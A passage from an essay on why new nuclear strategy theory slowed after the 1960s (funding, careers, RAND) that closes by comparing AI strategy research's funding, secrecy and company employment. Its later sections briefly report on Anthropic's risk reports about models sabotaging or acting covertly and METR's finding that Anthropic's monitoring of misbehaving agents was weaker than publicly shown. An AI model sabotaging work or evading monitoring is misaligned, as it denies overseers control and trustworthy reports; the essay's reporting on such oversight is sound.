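Bridget Coggins, another contributor, thinks Desch unfairly compares the average scholar of today, as measured by a survey, with a few famous men of the past. Many recent professors have served in government, and some of the earlier strategists were hardly academics at all. Albert Wohlstetter never finished a PhD and became a professor only in 1964, after most of his important work. Coggins accepts that fewer articles now recommend policies, but she thinks this is because most articles address a small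 part of a larger problem and their authors are properly modest about what one finding can prove.

Peter Dombrowski, who teaches at the Naval War College, puts more of the blame on officials, who in his experience mostly want research that supports what they already plan to do. He also points out that Desch's two main examples, Schelling and Walt Rostow, had enormous influence, and that Desch never convincingly shows that their methods caused their failures.

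These objections weaken Desch's case about influence more than they weaken the case that academic careers discouraged new concepts. Coggins's defense of modern scholarship even supports the claim about careers. If the safest way to build a career is to solve one small piece of a puzzle, few young scholars will try to replace the whole theory of deterrence. She expects someone to put the pieces together later. She may be right, but that is a slow way to produce a new theory.

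The timing is a bigger problem for Desch's argument, because political science was already becoming more "scientific" while nuclear strategy was at its most inventive. The strategists could ignore this trend because RAND and a few centers paid them, whatever their departments thought. Academic incentives therefore probably did little to end the golden age, though they could have slowed the recovery once most work in the field was done at universities.

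Political scientists were keen on theory, but they produced little new theory about nuclear weapons and more about other subjects. Walt points to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which explains war and rivalry by the lack of any authority above states. A scholar who wanted to be known as a theorist had good reason to explain international politics in general, and much less reason to spend ten years on a narrower question, such as whether a president would risk Chicago to defend Hamburg.

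### Ford tries to replace a generation

In the early 1970s Bundy and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised Eisenhower on disarmament, worried that the arms control experts of their generation would have no successors. According to a story told at Harvard, they planned a set of university centers over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado. Bundy made the plan a personal priority and bypassed much of the foundation's usual procedure.

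In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard received about $3 million and Cornell received $400,000 for five years. MIT and an institute in Geneva were also among the first recipients. Ford wanted to train experts, but its annual report also set the more ambitious aim of "replenishment of the intellectual capital of fundamental concepts and doctrines in the field." So by 1973 a major funder believed that the field needed new basic ideas as well as new people.

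The new centers succeeded in training scholars. Many of the prominent younger scholars Walt describes had spent time at one of them. Harvard's center supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year and 21 research fellows in the next, and more than 400 passed through it over the following quarter century. The journal *International Security* began there in 1976. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* followed in 1978, and Cornell University Press started a series of books on security in the early 1980s.

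The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation began making large grants in 1984. Walt puts its spending on peace and security research at $65 million between 1984 and 1992, and says it supported more than 350 graduate students and 140 faculty members between 1985 and 1988. An obituary of Ruth Adams, who directed the program for its first seven years, gives a total of $133 million for 655 recipients. The larger total may include non-research grants, since Adams supported activists as well as scholars.

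### Did the money buy new concepts?

The theory of offense and defense, which George Quester and Robert Jervis developed in 1977 and 1978, is probably the best candidate for a new concept from these years. Jervis asked whether attacking was easier than defending, and whether a government could tell its neighbor's offensive weapons from its defensive ones. Two frightened countries can both protect themselves without alarming each other if defending is easier and the two kinds of weapons can be told apart. But if attacking is easier, each has a reason to strike first even when neither wants a war.

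Scholars used offense-defense theory to explain events as far from the nuclear age as the outbreak of the First World War. But strategists had already worked out much of its reasoning for nuclear forces. Schelling had argued that when attacking is easier, each side's fear of surprise attack feeds the other's, and that invulnerable missiles would make attacking harder. Quester and Jervis extended these ideas to many other weapons and periods, but they did not show how the United States could make its promise to defend Europe with nuclear weapons believable.

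Much of the other work from the revival was historical, empirical or about conventional war. At Cornell, physicists who studied missile defense became well-known critics of Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. They helped organize a boycott, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top twenty departments had pledged not to work on the program. Ford and MacArthur could be pleased with this use of expert knowledge, but the argument that defenses would encourage an arms race was at least twenty years old.

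A lack of money does not explain the shortage of concepts well. Ford's appropriation was a fifth the size of the first RAND contract, which was worth about $23 million in 1973 prices. But RAND had to pay for a great deal of engineering, while a theorist like Schelling mainly needed time, and MacArthur's grants should have provided plenty of it.

The purpose of the grants may have mattered more. RAND's analysts had been free to change the question they were given, as they did with the bomber bases. Ford gave long grants and considerable freedom, but it asked for expertise on arms control, and the centers supplied it. Foundations could also be quite specific about what they wanted. In 2015, when two scholars asked MacArthur to support more work on a world without nuclear weapons, its staff told them to study "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers" instead.

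MacArthur tried to bring in new ideas from outside by encouraging anthropologists, sociologists and students of literature to write about security, and by helping to pay for a program that trained scholars in a second field. Walt calls the results mixed and says that most progress came from security specialists who borrowed from other disciplines. Outsiders had supplied many of the best ideas in the 1950s, but a mathematician who arrived at RAND in 1951 had almost no literature to master. A sociologist who took up deterrence in 1986 had to read thirty years of it to find out whether an idea was new. This is some evidence for the exhaustion explanation, since new people and new money did not produce what they had in the 1950s.

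### Money and fear came back together

The field's growth in the 1980s is hard to credit to foundations alone, because the danger of war also seemed to grow. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Reagan greatly increased military spending. A student who reached one of Ford's centers in 1974 might have finished a dissertation by 1978 and a book by 1982, just as the public was becoming frightened again. We would therefore expect a burst of publishing in the early 1980s whether the cause was foundation money or fear of war.

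Walt says that public concern also encouraged foundations to give more, and MacArthur's program began at one of the tensest points of the late Cold War. He calls the recovery "over-determined" because the end of the Vietnam War and better access to data also helped. He thinks the recovery began before the surge of grants, which then kept it going.

The Ford Foundation's first grants are better evidence that money mattered, because the foundation made them when US-Soviet relations were unusually good. Without the grants, universities would probably have had far fewer trained people ready when interest returned. But the new centers had been running for about six years when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and they had not ended the lull that Betts describes.

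### After the Cold War

Much of the private funding ended when the Soviet threat disappeared. The Ford Foundation turned to social justice and education at home. The MacArthur Foundation continued its research and writing grants on international security until 2005, but broadened them to include migration and the environment.

Even an endowment did not guarantee lasting support. In 1978 the Ford Foundation gave Cornell $500,000 to endow its Peace Studies Program, on condition that the university add $250,000 and give the program at least $30,000 a year, rising with inflation. Cornell never made the annual payments in full. A Cornell vice president warned in a 1983 memo that the university might be "delinquent" in its obligations, but Ford did not enforce them.

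The field survived anyway, partly because the revival had given it permanent jobs and journals. Walt predicted this in 1991, arguing that a graduate program without security specialists would now seem incomplete. According to Miller, in *International Security at Twenty-five*, the debates published in *International Security* after the Cold War included whether democracies fight each other and how useful realism is as a theory. The journal also gave more attention to ethnic and civil wars. Walt (2026), in *International Security at Fifty Years*, describes it as one of the most widely cited journals in international relations, though he was writing in the journal itself, and says its contents change constantly with world events.

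Government money returned after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mostly for problems other than nuclear strategy. In 2008 the Pentagon started the Minerva Research Initiative, which paid for university social science and typically spent $15 million to $20 million a year. Foundations linked to the libertarian businessmen Charles and David Koch spent about $25 million on university security centers between 2015 and 2019. The foundations favored scholars who wanted the United States to fight fewer wars abroad, and neither they nor the Pentagon intended their funding to revive nuclear theory.

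MacArthur was the main exception. Between 2015 and 2020 it spent $100 million on what it called a "big bet" on nuclear dangers, about four times Ford's 1973 appropriation after inflation. The program was meant to change policy, but MacArthur's own evaluation in 2021 found that international limits on nuclear weapons had become considerably weaker. The foundation then decided to leave the field. Its last grants included $21 million in 2022 to strengthen and diversify the workforce on nuclear issues. It also paid a Harvard project it had supported since the 1980s to run a research network on "rethinking" deterrence.

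Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration ended Minerva in 2025. So in the 2020s, unlike in the 1980s, fear of nuclear war rose while two important sources of funding disappeared.

Established scholars have kept writing about nuclear weapons. IDFR's *International Security* (2026), a contents list from the library of Malaysia's diplomatic institute, shows ten items in the journal's spring and summer issues. Judging by their titles, three are mainly about nuclear weapons. The spring issue has one article on nuclear first use and another on India's nuclear rivals, and the summer issue has one on whether new technology will make submarines vulnerable. Wohlstetter and Kaufmann would have recognized the questions about first use and submarines, though the technology has changed.

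A journal can go on for years publishing work by scholars who were trained when money was easier to find. Graduate students are more likely to be the first affected by the loss of funding, and if they choose other subjects now, the field will be short of scholars in the 2030s. Ford's first grants took most of a decade to produce a new group of scholars, so a foundation that waits until the 2030s will be too late to prevent the shortage.

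## What did the leading strategists do next, and what happened abroad?

Most of the men who had invented nuclear strategy were still working in the 1970s, so their later careers offer evidence about why new thinking slowed. If a strategist kept his job, money and access but took up other problems, that suggests nuclear strategy had run short of good questions. If he kept trying to write about the subject but did less well after losing the place where he had done his best work, that supports the institutional explanation.

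| Strategist | Born | Where he worked after 1965 | Main subjects after 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling | 1921 | Harvard | Segregation, self-control, arms control |
| Brodie | 1910 | RAND until 1966, then the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | War and politics, Clausewitz |
| Wohlstetter | 1913 | University of Chicago | Missile defense, the arms race, the spread of nuclear weapons |
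| Kahn | 1922 | Hudson Institute | Forecasts of economic and social change |
| Kaufmann | 1918 | MIT, Brookings, the Pentagon as a consultant | Defense budgets, conventional forces |
| Marshall | 1921 | RAND, the White House, then the Pentagon | Organizational behavior, net assessment |
| Schlesinger | 1929 | RAND until 1969, then government | Soviet behavior, limited nuclear options |

### Schelling changes the subject

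Schelling's career best supports the exhaustion explanation. He held his chair at Harvard from 1958 to 1990, according to *In Memoriam*, a notice from the research institute NECSI, so he never had to change subjects to earn a living. In 1969 he wrote a paper for RAND showing that neighborhoods can become sharply divided by race even if each family only wants some neighbors like itself. As with the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, people reacting to one another produce a result that none of them wanted. He stopped advising the government in 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia, but by then he had started on other problems.

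From 1976 to 1982 Schelling served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse and habitual behavior. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, describes how Schelling brought his idea of commitment to that work. Commitment means making a threat or an offer believable by giving up the freedom to back down. In Schelling's 1956 example, a buyer values a house at $20,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000 he would have gained $3,000 without the bet, but with it he would lose $2,000, so the seller knows he will refuse.

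Schelling came to think of an addict as two people in this kind of contest. The one who wants to quit has to restrict the choices of the one who will want the drug tomorrow. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview with Steelman, he said he started this work when the academy invited him onto the committee, where he was the only economist. The other members seemed to assume that addicts could do little for themselves. He pointed out that a former heroin user could avoid his old friends and the music he used to listen to, and take a different route to work.

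Schelling said he changed subjects because of an invitation. He didn't say that nuclear strategy had run out of questions, though he was looking back almost thirty years. Fontaine plausibly connects the change partly to détente and to a growing interest in social problems. But Schelling had first worked out his idea of commitment from negotiations over foreign aid, before he spent a summer at RAND in 1957, and deterrence was only one use for it. By the late 1960s he had probably applied it to deterrence about as thoroughly as he could, while hardly anyone had applied it to addiction.

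He never entirely left the subject of nuclear weapons. In the 2005 interview he talked about the taboo against using them, and cited Israel's restraint in the 1973 war and the Soviet Union's in Afghanistan. The concept was the same one he had written about in 1960, when he described a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, though the later decades gave him much better evidence for it.

### Brodie and Kahn after RAND

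Brodie left RAND gradually. A German chronology of his life, *Brodie, Bernard*, lists him as a visiting professor at UCLA from 1963 and a full professor from 1966. The Air Force was still interested in his work on nuclear strategy in June 1965, when it sponsored his memorandum on escalation. His quarrels with colleagues may have made UCLA more attractive.

At UCLA, Brodie wrote *War and Politics* (1973), his favorite of his own books according to Zellen's *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (2015). He also joined the historians Peter Paret and Michael Howard in a project to translate Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who treated war as an instrument of politics. They planned six volumes but produced only *On War*, in 1976.

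Brodie used his secure post at UCLA mostly to write about what wars are for. This interest did not arise simply because the nuclear questions had run out, since Zellen finds that he had consciously modeled *Strategy in the Missile Age* on Clausewitz as early as 1959. But he could have kept working on deterrence if he had thought there was much more to work out. His choice of subject therefore gives some support to the exhaustion explanation, though his published self-criticism also suggests that Vietnam had changed his mind about which questions mattered.

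Schutte writes that Kahn left RAND in 1962 because he felt frustrated and stymied. He wrote *On Escalation* after leaving, which shows he could still produce new theory without RAND. He then turned to forecasting, publishing *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967, and later wrote about Japan and the growth of the world economy. The Hudson Institute depended on contracts, so Kahn had to think about what clients would buy. His change of subject could therefore reflect demand as easily as a lack of ideas.

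### Wohlstetter keeps going, Kaufmann loses his clearance

Collbohm had fired Wohlstetter from RAND in 1963, before any of this. If Wohlstetter's work had depended on RAND, it should have faded. He kept his standing with the government. In 1965 McNamara made him the first person from outside the Pentagon to receive its highest honor, and Donald Rumsfeld gave it to him again in 1977.

Wohlstetter also kept writing about nuclear weapons. The collection by Zarate and Sokolski includes his 1969 case for defending American strategic forces, a 1976 attack on the idea of an arms race, and a 1983 essay on the bombing of innocent people. In the arms race work, he compared American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviets actually built. The forecasts had often been too low, which counted against the view that American exaggeration was driving the race. Howard later said this work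 did a great deal of good, though he detected "a distinct whiff of burning in the air" when Wohlstetter went after his opponents.

Wohlstetter's most original later work was on the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1976 he argued that a country could come very close to having a bomb without breaking the rules. It could separate plutonium from the used fuel of its power reactors, with inspectors watching, and say truthfully that the plutonium was for making electricity. If it then decided to build a bomb, it might need only days or weeks. Even if inspection worked as intended, the warning would come too late for other governments to act.

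Wohlstetter developed this substantive idea about nuclear strategy more than a decade after leaving RAND. His consulting firm, Pan Heuristics, studied the problem under a government contract, which partly replaced what he had lost by leaving. So RAND itself was not essential, and there was still something new to say about nuclear weapons. But on deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union, where he had made his name, he mostly defended and refined his earlier positions.

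He had also avoided full-time work in the Pentagon. In a 1986 interview that Li quotes, he said an adviser is most effective when he can step back from daily decisions and study a question as he defines it.

Kaufmann seems at first to fit the institutional explanation well. When Nixon took office, the government removed his security clearance, for reasons that are still unclear. He spent a few months at Brookings setting up a defense analysis group. Kissinger asked him back in 1970, but Kaufmann believed that Kissinger never forgave him for a harsh review of Kissinger's 1957 book, and that he had less influence as a result. He turned to defense budgets, and in June 1970 he told a Senate hearing how to choose among military programs and proposed saving $10 billion from plans for wars in Asia. The historian Trachtenberg, who interviewed Kaufmann and heard him lecture on budgets at MIT, told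 Li that Kaufmann did not seem very interested in the subject.

But Kaufmann had been losing interest in nuclear strategy for years. For a policy paper in 1961, Rowen assigned the section on strategic nuclear forces to Ellsberg and the one on conventional forces to Kaufmann, who was happy with the choice. Kaufmann recalled in 1986 that when officials discussed using nuclear weapons, their eyes might light up for 10 or 15 minutes before they thought of the risks. He had come to believe that no president would use them. Someone who believes this has little reason to invent new ways of using them, with or without a clearance. When he returned to the Pentagon as Schlesinger's speechwriter, he helped explain a doctrine that he did not find very convincing. When he lost his clearance, the main loss was probably his good advice to the government rather than any new theory.

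### Marshall and Schlesinger change the method

Marshall fits neither explanation well. He had a secure job, good access and plenty of consulting work, and he kept studying the competition with the Soviet Union. But he changed his method because he thought systems analysis led people to ask the wrong question, by treating the purchase of an airplane as a separate problem rather than as one move in a very long contest.

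He returned to RAND in March 1965 after 19 months at NATO headquarters in Paris, where he had found the work slow and the Europeans not very serious about their own defense. The strategists' group at RAND was much smaller than it had been. He proposed a program on organizational behavior, and RAND let him recruit three or four people. He visited James March, whose work with Richard Cyert explained companies' decisions by their internal conflicts and habits, and professors at the Harvard Business School.

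Marshall wanted to use this work to forecast Soviet forces. He proposed, among other things, that parts of the Soviet military try to keep their shares of the budget and usually succeed. Suppose, hypothetically, that air defense has received 20 percent of Soviet military spending for ten years. An analyst who assumes a perfectly rational opponent might expect that share to collapse once missiles make bombers less important. Marshall would expect it to stay close to 20 percent next year. Analysts could check whether his forecast was wrong, which they could rarely do with the older theory.

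RAND contributed to one of the best-known new ideas of the period, even though it was supposedly in decline. Graham Allison spent several summers there from 1967 while developing his models of government decisions. Schutte reports that Allison later called Marshall the main intellectual force behind the organizational model.

Institutions limited how far the program could go. In 1967 Marshall and the economist Sidney Winter asked the Air Force to support a study of how defense budgeting shapes military forces, but the Air Force never approved it. Marshall and Schlesinger wanted RAND to set up a management department, but Rowen created only a single post, director of strategic studies, and gave it to Schlesinger in the spring of 1968. Schlesinger left for Nixon's transition team after the November election, and Marshall took over. In September 1969 Kissinger telephoned Marshall to ask for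 his help in Washington. Marshall's first task was to find out how intelligence reached the president, and he discovered that Nixon had stopped reading the CIA's daily brief. The finding was useful but did not advance strategic theory.

In October 1973 Marshall became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which he ran for more than forty years. Net assessment goes beyond counting weapons to compare how two sides are doing in a military competition, including their organizations, costs and likely future. Marshall had complained in 1966 that tables of forces don't show what one country's forces could do against another's. Working in government gave him the secret data he needed to do better, but it also meant that few outsiders could read or criticize the results.

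Schlesinger stopped writing theory because he was so successful in government. Between 1969 and 1975 he worked at the Bureau of the Budget and headed the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the Defense Department. Balzer quotes a 1967 draft in which Schlesinger argued that the United States should calculate how much destruction is enough using the values of the country it wants to deter. This was a good reply to the fixed percentages of assured destruction. As defense secretary he told planners to consider what Soviet leaders valued most, including their control over a population in which Russians made up less than half. He had the power to try out his ideas, but he had brought most of them from RAND.

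Schelling's career supports the exhaustion explanation, and Brodie's does so less clearly. Marshall and Schlesinger show that people with a new method could still find work to do, but the government hired them away before they could build much of a program at RAND. Seven men are too few to settle the question. People also commonly change subjects after fifteen or twenty years, and all seven except Schlesinger were over 40 by 1966. Schelling's choices in middle age would have mattered much less if the field had had plenty of younger theorists.

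### Britain and France

In the United States, RAND turned to domestic policy and McNamara hired a large group of strategists. Nothing comparable happened in Britain or France, so if those changes caused the American slowdown, British and French theorists should have kept producing new ideas at their earlier pace.

The British did not keep developing new nuclear theory, though they had never produced as much of it as the Americans. The Institute for Strategic Studies opened in London in 1958 with money from the Ford Foundation, and Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) grew out of its discussions. The British government hired at least one strategist, Bull, who worked at the Foreign Office until 1967 and then moved to Australia. His best-known book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), is about how states maintain order without a government above them, and nuclear deterrence is only a part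 of it. Howard went on writing military history. Lawrence Freedman's *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (1981), perhaps the most widely used British book on the subject from the following years, was a history of other people's ideas.

French theorists had a different problem, because France was building its own bomb. Pierre Gallois, an air force general, argued in 1960 that a small nuclear force could deter a much larger power. As an invented example, suppose conquering France would bring the Soviet Union a gain of 10, and French retaliation would do 30 in damage. Soviet leaders should then leave France alone if they think the chance of retaliation is greater than one in three. More Soviet missiles would not change this, as long as enough French bombs would survive and reach their targets.

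Gallois also thought that no country would risk its own destruction for an ally. He therefore rejected extended deterrence, which American strategists had spent years trying to make believable, and concluded that each country needed its own nuclear weapons. In 1964 General André Beaufre argued that the French nuclear force could strengthen the whole alliance, because a second government able to start a nuclear war made the outcome harder for Moscow to predict. The sociologist Raymond Aron explained the American theories to French readers in 1963 and was skeptical of Gallois.

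These books all appeared by 1964, so the famous French works stop at about the same time as the American ones. Beaufre later wrote about revolutionary war, and Aron published a large study of Clausewitz in 1976, the same year Howard and Paret's translation appeared. Brodie, Howard and Aron had different employers in three countries, so a change at RAND can't easily explain why all three spent part of the 1970s on Clausewitz. But Brodie and Howard were working on the same project, which makes the overlap less of a coincidence.

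French theory did continue inside the defense ministry. In 1966 Lucien Poirier, an army officer in its planning center, wrote a study of a strategy France could adopt. He and other officers had to decide how France should respond to a Soviet attack on Germany, when neither surrendering nor destroying Moscow was attractive. French doctrine eventually called for using short-range nuclear weapons as a final warning before attacking Soviet cities. This was close to Schelling's idea of raising the risk step by step, although the French doctrine had only one step.

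Britain and France are not independent tests, because their strategists read the American books and went to the same conferences. Relations with the Soviet Union also improved for all three countries at about the same time, which could have reduced interest in nuclear war in each of them. France was an exception even though de Gaulle was pursuing his own détente with Moscow in 1966. His officers still had theory to work out because they had a new nuclear force and had not yet decided what it was for.

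## Do the same pressures of money and access bear on AI strategy research?

Like the French officers of 1966, people who study AI strategy still have basic questions to work out. AI strategy research is the study of how societies should handle the arrival of very capable AI, including how fast to build it, who should control it, and how one country should respond to another's progress. It overlaps with technical AI safety research, and the same donors pay for much of both.

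### Who compares the two fields

Scholars often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear domain. Fewer writers compare the experts in the two fields.

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the scientists who pushed for the Manhattan Project and the analysts who worried about a "missile gap" between 1957 and 1962. Both groups wrongly believed they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy. Nazi Germany had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the Americans feared. The essay describes the atmosphere at RAND and finds similarities among the people now working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It advises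 them to find out whether they are really in a race, to be careful when others emphasize secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also uses the missile gap as a warning, drawing on Daniel Ellsberg's memoir. It accepts that some sprints for new military technology are justified, and recommends better intelligence about other countries' capabilities and intentions.

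The missile gap also complicates the case for giving strategists more access. Ellsberg and his colleagues had security clearances and were still wrong, because the secret estimates they could read were wrong. An outsider without clearance could have been closer to the truth by doubting the estimates.

Other writers treat nuclear strategy as a model. In *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2023), RAND president Jason Matheny connects the organization's Cold War tradition of inventing methods for thinking about catastrophe with the risks of AI. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that nuclear deterrence theory is unrivaled as a body of strategic thought and still useful for AI.

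These writers want AI researchers to copy the nuclear strategists' methods or avoid their mistakes, and say less about why nuclear theory slowed down. So their warnings about secrecy and expert power compare the two fields directly, but the parallels in funding and hiring are mostly inferences from each field's separate history.

### A few large donors

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what the main private donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. It has no separate figure for strategy.

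| Donor | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Smaller funders on the list | about 30 | about 50 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. On these figures, it provided a little over 70 percent of the total in 2025. If it had cut its grants in half, the field would have lost $200 million, more than all the other donors gave together. Its share should fall to about 56 percent in 2026 if the other donors give as much as the digest forecasts. Some of the estimates are rough. For example, the digest doubles Longview's figure for the first half of the year to estimate the full year,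 and it may count some money twice when one donor gives through another.

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Coefficient's position in charitable funding to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. It says the comparison fits AI safety less well than some other causes, because AI safety has several other donors. Coefficient seems to share the concern, arguing in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that the field depends too much on a few major donors.

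RAND did its most inventive work while almost all its money came from one broad Air Force contract, which suggests that a single funder is not always bad for new ideas. A donor that pays people for several years and lets them change the question might do more for new theory than ten donors who each want a report on a particular bill. Coefficient usually finds projects to fund through its own research rather than through applications. This could help an unknown researcher with an odd idea, but only if someone at Coefficient notices them. Nobody seems to have measured whether its grants make AI strategists more or less original.

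In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND itself more than $15 million for work on AI and other emerging technologies. The grants came to around 4 percent of RAND's annual revenue, which ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* put at over $350 million at about that time. RAND could easily survive the loss of this money, though its research on AI would probably shrink. It depended far more on the Air Force in its early years.

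Money is also starting to come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to become the third-largest donor on the list in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic recently gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. If such money reaches strategists, they may be reluctant to recommend a policy that would greatly reduce the stock's value.

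### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy closed the Future of Humanity Institute on April 16, 2024, for reasons that had little to do with a shortage of donors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and it became one of the first university centers to work on AI strategy. According to its closing statement, it faced growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

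A larger donation could not have solved this problem, because the institute was no longer allowed to raise money. Yale's quarrel with its Institute of International Studies in 1951 was similar, but most of that group moved together to Princeton. The Oxford researchers scattered, some to other research groups and some to AI companies, so the field probably lost a place to train people more than it lost the people themselves. This comparison is an inference, and the closure of one institute is weak evidence about whether universities in general are becoming less friendly to such work.

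### Strategists inside companies and governments

In the 1960s a nuclear strategist who wanted to affect policy went to the Pentagon. An AI strategist can choose between a government and a company, and the company may have more control over the technology.

Matheny has held several of these jobs. Before he took over RAND, he directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office, founded a center on emerging technology at Georgetown University, and led technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. Henry Rowen had a similar career, leaving RAND for the Pentagon and later returning to run it.

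No nuclear strategist had a career much like Holden Karnofsky's. He co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient grew, and helped lead Coefficient for years while writing widely read essays on AI strategy. He then joined Anthropic. In October 2025 he co-wrote, as one of four main authors, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed whether the company's own models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible."

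Like Enthoven when he wrote his memoranda on the size of the missile force, Karnofsky was a capable strategist answering a question his employer needed answered. Parts of Enthoven's memoranda are still secret, but Anthropic published Karnofsky's report, along with an internal review and an outside one, so readers could criticize his argument while it still mattered.

There is some evidence that employers limit what strategists write. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, said when he left in October 2024 that he found it hard to publish on every subject he considered important, because the company had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company. This is one man's account of why he left, and it doesn't show which papers went unwritten. Still, it is more direct than the evidence that Kaufmann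 held back while he wrote for the Pentagon.

Other employed researchers criticize the industry quite freely. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, now publishes essays with a note that her views are not her employer's. In one, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she writes that the science of how people might lose control of AI is at an early stage, and that AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

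The loss of research time may matter more than any rule about publishing. A strategist who works on a company's risk report for a year can't use that year to study, for example, how two governments could verify an agreement to slow AI development. This is an inference from what happened in the Pentagon, and nobody has counted how many AI strategists have moved to company work.

### The examples Anthropic withheld

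Outsiders also lack some of the evidence they would need to judge AI companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a series of numbered claims to make its case about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or the ability to act unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm if something went wrong. The report has more than eighty pages and lists its own limitations, so outsiders can dispute the reasoning, but Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the public version.

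METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring, the system it uses to catch its AI agents misbehaving, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

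A careful reader of the public report could not have reached that conclusion. Americans in the 1960s made a similar mistake when they heard McNamara describe assured destruction and took it for the war plan. In both cases, incomplete public information made people too confident, though METR does not draw this comparison. METR corrected the impression of Anthropic's monitoring about two months after the report came out, whereas scholars waited more than twenty years for the text of the first SIOP briefing. The public still has to take METR's word for the correction because the examples remain private.

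METR also worked under terms that would have been familiar at RAND. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But an organization that knows its host can block a report may choose its words more carefully from the start.

Anthropic has since changed the terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic 2026) announced that a METR team was getting roughly the access an employee would have. Dmytro Syzov (2026) says in a Ukrainian news report that six researchers will get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how it designs its models, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was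 justified.

In an encouraging early test, METR was willing to disagree with a company that had just given it access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

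METR could still come to depend on that access. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold none of its equity and do not rely on it for money, which removes one conflict of interest. But if METR's reputation depends on seeing what others can't, it will have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, as RAND had with the Air Force. Access to several companies would help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so offending one company would not have ended the project.

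Cotra's essay also points out that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't examine. METR can tell a university researcher that the monitoring is weak, but she needs the examples behind that judgment to work out a better theory of monitoring. Outsiders who wanted to study nuclear command and control in the 1960s had much the same problem.

### A secret framework for testing models

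The US government is withholding information too. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration completed a voluntary framework under which companies tell the government about their most advanced models and let it review them before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not published the framework.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all.

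The government withheld the seven-page framework under three exemptions, which cover classified national security information, information that another law protects, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. Protect Democracy had also asked who the framework's "trusted partners" are and what legal authority the government relies on. A strategist who wants to know whether pre-release testing could work therefore can't see what the government asks of companies or who helps it decide.

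This is the closest parallel with nuclear secrecy, because the government cites national security in both cases. But publishing a target list would have helped the Soviet Union defend itself, whereas it is much less obvious how an enemy would use the legal basis for a voluntary program. Some details of the tests might help people evade them, but outsiders can't tell how much of the document is sensitive without seeing it.

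### What outsiders can still do

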